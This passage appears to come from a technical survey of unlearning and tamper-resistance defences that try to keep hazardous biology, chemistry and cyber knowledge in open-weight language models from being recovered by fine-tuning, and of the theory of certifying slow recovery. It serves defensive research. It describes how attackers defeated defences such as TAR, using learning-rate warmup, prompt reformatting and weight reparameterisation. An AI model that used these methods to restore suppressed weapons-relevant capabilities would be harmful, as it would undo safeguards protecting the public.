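| Chemical security | 68.2% | 56.5% | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% | 60.7% | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% |

TAR kept the attacks from recovering most of the hazardous knowledge, but it lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 points on average. A milder setting may be a better tradeoff. With a quarter of the weight on the suppression term, the biosecurity model's general knowledge score fell by only 4.8 points, and its WMDP accuracy after the attacks was 39.9%.

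The protection also depended on which attacks the developers had simulated. An early version failed when attackers fine-tuned it on retained data and then on hazardous text, which raised its WMDP accuracy to 58.7%. Adding a short version of this attack to the inner loop lowered that accuracy to 29.7%. Developers can therefore fix known weaknesses this way, but the model may still be vulnerable to attacks they didn't simulate.

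When Qi and colleagues reran three published 1,000-step attacks on TAR, the best run of each raised biosecurity accuracy above 60%. In the runs that failed, the gradients were enormous in the first few steps, which probably changed the weights so much that the model broke. When they raised the learning rate gradually over 100 steps and then lowered it again, the attack worked reliably. Much of TAR's protection therefore seems to have come from making fine-tuning unstable, which a careful attacker can avoid.

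Fine-tuning on the retained biology text alone also restored most of the accuracy, so the hazardous knowledge must still have been in the model. With an earlier release of the TAR model, testers could recover some of it just by changing the prompt. Accuracy rose from near 25% to over 45% when they put the questions in Llama's chat format and read the answers from the full replies. The developers traced this to hazardous text in their retain set and trained a new model on cleaned data. This fixed the problem, but Qi and colleagues found the new model overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

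### Looking for a flatter minimum

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a much cheaper way to prepare for changes to the weights. Instead of simulating a whole attack, it looks for weights where the suppression loss stays low even after the worst small change $\delta$:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} L_f(\theta + \delta) + L_r(\theta), \qquad \delta \approx \rho\, \frac{g_f}{\|g_f\|}$$

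Suppose two minima have the same suppression loss, but the curvature is 100 at one and 1 at the other. If fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 at the sharp minimum and 0.005 at the flat one. The method computes two gradients per suppression step, one to find $\delta$ and one to update the weights.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran NPO with and without SAM in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. Some of their tests used models that had never learned about the TOFU authors, and the aim was to stop an attacker from teaching the models about them. The TOFU rows below give a score for how easily the answers could be extracted from Qwen3.5-9B after five epochs of the attack. The WMDP rows give Zephyr-7B's accuracy after 125 steps. Lower is better throughout.

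| Test | No defence | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, attacker uses the defender's questions | 90.9 | 66.7 | 48.1 |
| TOFU, attacker uses other questions about the same authors | 90.9 | 93.2 | 93.0 |
| WMDP biology | 65.4 | 36.4 | 38.5 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 43.8 | 31.1 | 35.6 |

When the attacker used the defender's own questions, SAM lowered the score on all six models. With other questions about the same authors, it clearly helped on only one. This may be because $\delta$ protects against the direction the defender's data would push the weights, and new data pushes them in a different direction. Xiao and colleagues also found that SAM's benefits were inconsistent and often came with some loss of general ability.

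A developer could instead push the weights far from their original values, as one suppression method tested by Wybitul and colleagues did, so that an attacker would have to move them further to undo the suppression. But distance is a poor measure of protection, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections can change the weights a lot without changing the model's behaviour.

### Restricting the update

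Suppression can work by damaging something much more general than the target. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* reports that a model made to forget that Paris is the capital of France also forgot, about 75% as strongly, that Rome is the capital of Italy. The unlearning had apparently weakened the model's understanding of the word "capital". Training on any other capital could repair that, which would explain why facts outside the attacker's training data come back too.

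Their remedy, Disruption Masking, changes a weight only if the suppression and retain gradients have the same sign there:

$$\tilde{g}_{f,i} = \begin{cases} g_{f,i} & \text{if } g_{f,i}\, g_{r,i} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To first order, every change then also lowers the retained loss, at least on the current batch. Disruption Masking is much stricter than the projection described in the section on alternating. If $g_f = (3, -1, 2)$ and $g_r = (1, 2, -1)$, projection gives $(3.17, -0.67, 1.83)$, which is almost the original update, while Disruption Masking gives $(3, 0, 0)$. The researchers had tried projection and found that it helped, but not enough.

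They combined the mask with simulated attacks in a method called MUDMAN, which they report outperformed TAR by 40%. They suspect that the attacks help because suppression soon makes an ability undetectable in the gradient. Fine-tuning a copy of the model makes the ability detectable again, so suppression can continue. One simulated attacker worked as well as several.

A commenter on the post objected that loss on the retained data had risen so much in one comparison that the model might be useless, and that accuracy on hazardous questions had fallen surprisingly little. One of the researchers agreed about the accuracy but reported that a newer version had lowered it from 40% to 28%, with hardly any rise in general loss and no retain steps. If that result holds up, a selective enough update could make alternating with retain steps unnecessary.

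The newer version removes irrelevant representations before computing the gradients. Xiao and colleagues tested a method of this kind, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which removes the dominant components that many inputs share from each suppression gradient. Their own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes such components from the representations before computing the suppression loss:

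$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (h \cdot v_k)\, v_k$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average representation and the other $v_k$ are the principal components with the most variance. The results given earlier for "avoiding shared components" used both methods together. The next table separates them. It gives accuracy on held-out WMDP questions after the attacker trained on others, and general knowledge in the biology runs:

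| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 57.6% | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| With MCU | 52.0% | 57.5% | 60.3% |
| With CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| With both | 31.6% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement. MCU adds little by itself but several points when combined with CIR. As a control, Xiao and colleagues replaced the dominant components in MCU with the same number of random directions. Accuracy after the attack was then 37.6% on cybersecurity and 29.7% on biology, about the same as with CIR alone, so the choice of directions matters. The number of components also matters. On biology, accuracy after the attack was 36.7% with only two components, worse than without MCU, while four to 32 components worked well.

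### Keeping the knowledge in removable parameters

If a developer could decide during training where a network stores a subject, removing the subject would be easy. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which parts of the network each example can train. They replace a unit's activation $a$ with

$$a' = m\,a + (1 - m)\,\text{sg}(a)$$

where $\text{sg}$ leaves the value unchanged but blocks the gradient. When $m = 0$, the unit still contributes to the prediction, but the example can't train the weights that feed into it through that unit. The developer adds some new units, makes protected text train mainly those, and deletes them after training. A few ordinary training steps then repair the damage from the deletion.

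They compared routing with filtering in a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The protected stories were those that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When every protected story was labeled, filtering was the most robust method, and routing did about as well as RMU after a correction for routing's damage to other stories. When some labels were missing, routing was more robust than filtering but still did more damage to the other stories.

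Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to what they call absorption. Once the new units have learned to predict protected text, they also help predict similar unlabeled text. This reduces the prediction error on that text, so training does less to teach the subject to the rest of the network. In another experiment, they routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of a model's representations. The tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento".

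Their test on a larger model is harder to interpret. They routed 20 words such as "virus" and "genome" to 80 units in each of eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text but by 1.94 on general text, so the deletion was not selective. After 32 repair steps and 20 steps of training on two hazardous documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher on the biology text and 0.03 higher on general text, but training on only two documents is a very weak attack.

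Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and called the result selective gradient masking. They reserve some attention heads and other units in every block of the network and treat each text according to its label:

| Text | Prediction uses | Update changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as protected | The whole network | Only the reserved parameters |
| Labelled as retained | The network with the reserved parameters set to zero | Only the other parameters |
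| Uncertain | The whole network | All parameters |

Leaving out the reserved parameters when training on retained text prepares the network for their deletion. Selective masking also computes all the gradients normally before discarding the unwanted ones, whereas gradient routing blocks gradients partway through the network, which distorts the updates to other weights and still lets some protected text train them.

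Shilov and colleagues used masking to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Reaching a given loss on other subjects took 6% more computation than with ordinary training. They then fine-tuned the model on biology until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model. This took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after RMU, 85 million after filtering out the biology articles, and 92 million after a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking was therefore no harder to undo than strict filtering, but it struck a better balance between forgetting biology and keeping other subjects, including neighbouring ones.

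Masking also worked better than filtering at removing Spanish from a bilingual model when some labels were missing, although it did more damage to the model's English. Less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the other parameters as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but these models are all tiny.

Both methods have to be in place during pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) instead applies masking to a mixture-of-experts model that already has the hazardous knowledge. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Hazardous text trains only a set of removable experts, while general text trains only the original experts and cannot use the removable ones. According to the paper, hazardous knowledge in the original experts should decay because nothing reinforces it. But the attention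 layers and other shared parameters stay frozen, so any hazardous knowledge they hold will remain.

### Distilling into a new network

If a developer trains a new network to copy a suppressed model's outputs, the new network should learn little of any knowledge still hidden in the old weights. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* describes this step, called distillation, as a proven way to increase resistance to fine-tuning, for developers who can afford it.

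Running a teacher of the same size adds about two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, so distillation takes a third more compute than ordinary training on the same text. If the new network needs a fifth as many tokens as the original pretraining, the total is about 27% of the pretraining compute. A developer who already planned to distil the model into a smaller one would need little extra compute.

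Starting from partly randomised weights can reduce the cost. If $w$ is a weight in the suppressed model and $\varepsilon$ is random noise, the new network might start from

$$w' = (1 - a)\,w + a\,\varepsilon$$

With $a = 0$ this is a copy of the suppressed model, and with $a = 1$ it is an entirely new network. A larger $a$ leaves less hidden knowledge to recover, but the network has to relearn more of its general ability from the teacher. The commenter on the post expects this approach to be more promising than simulated attacks when the stakes are high, because the developer doesn't have to guess how an attacker will fine-tune the model.

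The student also inherits any damage that suppression did to the teacher's general ability. If the teacher consistently gives the right answer the lowest probability, distilling on protected text would teach the student to do the same, and the answer could still be recovered by picking the least likely option. Distilling only on retained text avoids this, but the student should then resemble a model trained on filtered data, with similar limits on its protection.

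### Sealing the gradient

Li and colleagues try to make the protected subject hard to learn, whether or not the model already knows it. Their method, Gradient-Sealed Unlearning, uses the gates inside many current language models. A gate applies the function $\phi(u) = u/(1 + e^{-u})$ to its input $u = w \cdot h$, where $w$ is the gate's weights and $h$ is the signal from earlier layers. The gradient that reaches the weights is

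$$c\,\phi'(u)\,h$$

where $c$ depends on the rest of the network. The slope $\phi'(u)$ is 0.5 at $u = 0$, but its size is only 0.027 at $u = -5$ and 0.0004 at $u = -10$. If protected text always produces a very negative $u$, it can barely train that gate.

The method has three stages:

1. Briefly fine-tune a copy of the model on protected text and see which gate inputs rise the most.
2. Select the gates with the largest rises and discard the copy.
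3. Return to the original weights and train with a suppression loss, a retain loss and a sealing loss.

For a threshold $\tau < 0$, the sealing loss on the selected gates is

$$L_{\text{seal}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, u - \tau)^2\big]$$

The copy helps predict where later learning will happen. When Li and colleagues blocked all updates to the 10% of channels selected using the copy, a model learned 24% less from new protected text, and blocking random channels had a smaller effect. But about three quarters of the learning still happened outside the selected channels. In the sealed model they examined, the average slope of the selected gates had fallen by only 24% on protected text, and fine-tuning partly reversed the drop. Training can also change earlier layers, which changes $h$ and can reopen a gate.

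On TOFU, sealing usually slowed the attacker a little. When the attacker used questions the defender had not seen, sealing lowered the extraction score after five epochs from 16.3 to 12.4 on the smallest Llama model and from 26.4 to 21.8 on Qwen3.5-4B. On Qwen3.5-9B, however, the score was 92.9 with sealing and 90.9 without any defence. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the highest score an attacker reached while keeping at least 90% of the model's usefulness was 86 with sealing and 54 without it.

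On hazardous biology questions, accuracy after the attack was 34.1% with sealing, 34.8% with RMU and 65.4% with no defence. The gap between sealing and RMU is probably tiny because the attack was weak, since stronger ones have undone RMU easily. Li and colleagues used 150 steps at a learning rate of 0.000004, while the attacks that Qi and colleagues repeated on TAR used 1,000 steps at five times that rate. There is also some evidence against the general idea, as MUDMAN lists several ways of shrinking the gradients available to an attacker among the methods that failed.

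### Comparing costs and protection

Casper and colleagues report that the best of these defences last for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when outsiders test them, and models with the more durable defences tend to lose general knowledge and fluency. When they wrote, no benchmark had thoroughly compared all the main types of method. The figures below come from five different tests, marked A to E, and only figures with the same letter can be compared. For example, after an attack, models treated with RMU answered 64.9% of hazardous biology questions correctly in test A, 49.8% in test B and 34.8% in test C.

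| Method | Extra compute | Retained performance lost | Result after attack | RMU in the same test | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 48,000 simulated fine-tuning steps | 12.6 points | 35.2% accuracy | 64.9% | A |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | Finding and removing shared components | 0.6 points | 26.4% accuracy | 49.8% | B |
| NPO with SAM | A second gradient for each suppression step | At most 5% | 38.5% accuracy | 34.8% | C |
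| Gradient sealing | A short fine-tuning run on a copy, then suppression | At most 5% | 34.1% accuracy | 34.8% | C |
| Selective gradient masking | 6% more pretraining | None after the extra training | 92 million tokens to recover | 13 million | D |
| Gradient routing | 32 repair steps after pretraining | Loss higher by 0.03 | Loss still higher by 0.18 | Not tested | E |

- Test A: average over 26 fine-tuning attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In the repeat runs by Qi and colleagues, the best attacks on TAR exceeded 60%.
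- Test B: held-out biology questions after training on other questions, with Llama 3.1 8B.
- Test C: biology questions after 125 fine-tuning steps, with Zephyr-7B.
- Test D: biology tokens needed to match an ordinary 254-million-parameter model.
- Test E: loss on hazardous biology text after 20 steps of training on two documents, with a 700-million-parameter model.

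## Whether a measurement at release can guarantee slow recovery

A recovery test covers only the attacks that someone has tried, so a better attack could always be faster. A developer would prefer to measure something in the finished model and calculate from it the minimum time any attack would need. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues proved that the amount of information left in the model is not enough by itself for this calculation.

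### What a certificate promises

A certificate is a lower bound on recovery time, the first step $\tau^{\epsilon}$ at which the loss on the attacker's data falls to the threshold $\epsilon$. The developer calculates it from the released model:

$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \le \inf_{\mathcal{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; \mathcal{A})$$

Here $\gamma(\theta)$ is the measurement, $B$ converts it into a number of steps, and the right-hand side is the recovery time under the fastest attack that the guarantee covers. The bound has to hold for every model in the class the developer applies it to. If the loss starts above the threshold, recovery always takes at least one step, so a bound is useful only if it is greater than one.

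Mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, is an obvious candidate for the measurement. When a developer filters protected examples out of the training data, the relevant quantity is the mutual information between the weights and those particular examples. It is zero if nothing in training depended on them, though the model may still have learned related things from the retained data.

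For unlearning, the relevant quantity is how much information the model's internal representation of an input contains about the correct label. If it contains none, no method can use the representation to predict the label better than by guessing from how common each label is.

### Equal information, unequal speed

Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and predicts $abx$. The input $x$ is either 1 or −1 and the right answer is $x$, so the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2$. One developer releases the model with $a = 0.05$ and $b = 2$, and another with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$. Both models predict $0.1x$, so their outputs carry the same information about the answer. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first model needs 3 gradient steps to bring the loss below 0.02, and the second needs 17. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so a large $b$ makes $a$ change quickly.

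Common neural networks also have many sets of weights that compute the same function but learn at different speeds. A certificate that uses only information must give all of them the same lower bound on recovery time, which can't exceed the recovery time of the set that recovers fastest.

Rosati and colleagues use a linear model to show that the fastest version need not be slow when the information is zero. The model's output is $W\phi(x) + b$, where $\phi(x)$ is a fixed set of features, perhaps from a pretrained network. Setting $W$ to zero makes the output the same for every input, so it reveals nothing about the label. But the effect of a small change in $W$ depends only on $\phi(x)$, so each weight can still influence the output exactly as it could before $W$ was set to zero.

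In the simplest case, $x$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the right answer is again $x$, and the model predicts $ax$ with $a = 0$. The loss $\frac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$ has gradient −1 at $a = 0$, so a single gradient descent step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1 and reduces the loss to zero. A certificate based only on information therefore can't guarantee that recovery takes more than one step when the information is zero. The example also covers filtering, because a developer could leave $a$ at its starting value and train a separate set of weights on the retained data.

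Zero information doesn't imply fast recovery either. In the model that predicts $abx$, gradient descent recovers from the weights $(0, 1)$ in one step of size 1, but it never moves the weights $(0, 0)$ because both gradients are zero there. An attacker could start them moving by slightly changing one weight.

To test the linear construction on a real network, Rosati and colleagues froze a language model with 160 million parameters and added an output layer that always produced zero at release. When they trained the layer to sort news articles into four topics, it typically reached 70% accuracy after one step. When they multiplied the features entering the layer by 0.02, it took about 306 steps, although the output still carried no information at release. A learning rate 2,500 times as high would exactly cancel that slowdown.

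In another experiment, the researchers made a small BERT classifier forget two of the four topics. Rewriting its weights in an equivalent form cut its recovery time from 280 steps to 25, though they tried this with only one seed. A BERT model that had never learned to classify the topics took about 75 steps, compared with an average of 252 for models that had learned two topics and then forgotten them. The comparison is imperfect because the model that had never learned the topics was also much worse at the other two, but it shows that a model can take longer to relearn a task than another model takes to learn it for the first time.

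Rosati and colleagues also re-examined the 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance*. They found that rewriting the weights without changing what either model computed could make the filtered model recover as fast as the unfiltered one, or faster.

### How training order changes recovery time

Recovery time can also depend on when a model was trained on the protected data. Suppose a model's prediction is a single number $\theta$, which starts at zero, and its loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$. One protected example has a label $Y$ of either 1 or −1, and every retained example has the label 0. The developer trains on all the examples in some order with a step size of 0.5.

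Retain steps before the protected example leave $\theta$ at zero. The protected example moves it to $0.5Y$, and each later retain step halves it. If $k$ retain steps follow, the final value is $0.5^{k+1}\,Y$.

The attacker then trains on the protected example with a step size of 0.1. Each step multiplies the remaining error by 0.9 and the loss by 0.81. If $L_0$ is the loss at release and the threshold is 0.01, recovery takes

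$$\tau = \left\lceil \frac{\log(L_0 / 0.01)}{-2 \log 0.9} \right\rceil$$

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up.

| Retain steps after the protected example | $\theta$ at release | Loss at release | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.5\,Y$ | 0.125 | 12 |
| 1 | $0.25\,Y$ | 0.281 | 16 |
| 4 | $0.031\,Y$ | 0.469 | 19 |
| 20 | $0.0000005\,Y$ | 0.500 | 19 |
| Protected example left out | 0 | 0.500 | 19 |

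In the first four rows, anyone who can read $\theta$ exactly can tell from its sign whether $Y$ was 1 or −1. The weights therefore hold the same information about the protected example in all four, but recovery takes 12 steps in the first row and 19 in the fourth. Recovery also takes 19 steps in the last row, where the weights hold no information about $Y$.

The protected step here is ordinary training. Replacing it with gradient ascent shows what may happen when a suppression schedule ends with retain steps. One ascent step of size 0.5 from zero gives $\theta = -0.5Y$ and a loss of 1.125, and recovery takes 23 steps. Adding one retain step reduces that to 21, and adding many reduces it to 19. Final retain steps therefore lengthen recovery if the model has recently learned the protected data, and shorten it if suppression has made the model worse on that data than a model never trained on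 it. In both cases, the sign of $\theta$ still reveals the label.

In a real network, some suppression can remain after the final steps in directions where the retained loss is flat, so a developer should run the same recovery test before and after those steps.

Rosati and colleagues looked for the order effect in the 160-million-parameter language model. They moved a fixed block of training on a target task to different points in a long run of general text, then measured how quickly the model relearned the task. Recovery tended to be faster when the block came later, with a sharp drop in relearning time for sorting news articles and a small one for a text-generation task. They didn't measure how much information the weights held, so only the scalar example shows that the information can stay the same.

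A long final stage of ordinary training might do more than weaken the effect of the last few updates. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on English and French, then on English only (*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*). Well before step 100 the model had stopped writing French, but its internal representations of French began to degrade only after about step 100. The model recovered French immediately if French returned to the training data before then, but relearning was much harder afterwards.

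In Luo and colleagues' experiments on an artificial grammar, the time it took to suppress the output was inversely proportional to the learning rate. The time it took to lose the representations was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate, because that loss came from the accumulated noise of many updates. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression would take ten times as many steps and losing the representations a hundred times as many. A short final stage at a low learning rate may therefore change a model's output without causing the representations to be lost. A penalty for moving away from the original weights, which some suppression objectives include, could delay or prevent that loss. The experiments used no gradient ascent, so the timing could differ in an alternating schedule.

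The order of training data also affects how easily a behavior can be suppressed. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained copies of five language models on the same four datasets, changing only where a set of refusals came in the order. They then used three methods to try to make each copy unlearn the refusals. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the refusals were hardest to suppress when the model had learned them last. Two copies that gave nearly identical predictions before unlearning could still behave differently during it, so measuring a model's outputs at release doesn't reliably predict how further training will change it.

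### How far the argument reaches

One counterexample is enough for the proof, because the guarantee it rules out would have to hold for every model with the same amount of information. The proof doesn't show that filtering and suppression fail to slow recovery in practice, and results such as Glarou and Jaggi's measurements of recovery effort still hold for the attacks they used. A developer could also look for a guarantee that covers fewer models. The one-step example is easy for the attacker because its input already contains the answer.

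The attacker in these proofs has the protected examples and their labels. If an attacker instead wants a fact such as the World Health Organization's founding date, and the weights and the attacker's data together hold no information about it, no amount of training will let the model do better than guessing. Removing information can therefore protect facts that the attacker doesn't have, but it can't guarantee that a model will be slow to learn facts that the attacker supplies.

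The re-examination of the filtered models is weaker evidence than the proofs. Rosati and colleagues at one point call the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* simply an artefact of how its weights represent the model, but they later limit their conclusion to the runs and training budget they tested. They used one short attack, with three runs per model version.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence in favour of filtering. At the highest learning rate tested, a filtered model took an average of 126 steps to exceed 60% on questions about hazardous biology, compared with 66 for TAR, the next slowest of ten defences. The filtered model was pretrained separately from the Llama model used for the other defences, which may explain part of the gap.

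### What could support a guarantee

A lower bound on recovery time needs a limit on how much progress each attack step can make. If no permitted step can reduce the protected loss by more than $\delta$, then

$$\tau^\epsilon \ge \frac{L_0 - \epsilon}{\delta}$$

If the loss has to fall by 2 and each step can lower it by at most 0.001, recovery takes at least 2,000 steps. It is hard to prove that the per-step limit holds throughout the attack. Training changes a network's features, so gradients that are small at release can grow later.

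Some existing theory gives an upper bound on recovery time, but guaranteeing slow recovery requires a lower bound. Zheng and colleagues try to slow an attacker by raising the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the protected loss's largest curvature to its smallest. For a bowl-shaped loss and a suitable step size, a standard theorem shows that each step multiplies the squared distance from the minimum by at most $1 - 1/\kappa$. With $\kappa = 100$, the squared distance is guaranteed to fall tenfold within 230 steps, but it may do so much sooner. For example, if the curvatures are 100 and 1, the step size is 0.01 and the model is off the minimum only in the steep direction, the attacker reaches the minimum in one step.

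Nguyen and colleagues derive bounds in the useful direction. For small enough steps, the bound has the form

$$\text{remaining loss after } t \text{ steps} \;\ge\; \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t} \times \text{initial loss} \;-\; G_t$$

where both losses are measured above the minimum and $G_t$ is a weighted sum of the squared gradients along the attacker's path. Recovery must be slow if $\kappa$ is large and the gradients stay small. But nobody can read the later gradients off the released model, so this isn't yet a certificate. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss and an attacker who computes each gradient on the whole dataset.

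Their defence, BECON, tries to meet both conditions, but the results show that it delays harmful fine-tuning without preventing it. When an attacker fine-tuned a protected Llama model on harmful examples, 1% of its answers were harmful after five epochs, 27% after twenty and 50% after fifty.

A developer could also make the loss so steep that ordinary learning rates break the model. Rosati and colleagues do this in their paper on convergence rates, without noticeably changing the model's outputs. With a strong enough setting, every attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model failed at all five learning rates they tried. However, the change also blocks harmless fine-tuning, and an attacker who understands it can convert the model into a larger equivalent one that learns quickly again. Rosati and colleagues prove that the work this takes grows only linearly with the size of the enlarged model.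 In a test on a 360-million-parameter model, the attacker needed a network about four times as large as the protected one to undo one setting, and about ten times as large to undo a setting a hundred times as strong.

These limits apply when the attacker holds the weights and can choose the optimiser, the step size and an equivalent form of the model. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can set all three itself and cap the number of steps. A guarantee that depends on these restrictions is therefore more plausible, although the company would still have to prove how quickly the protected loss can fall under them.
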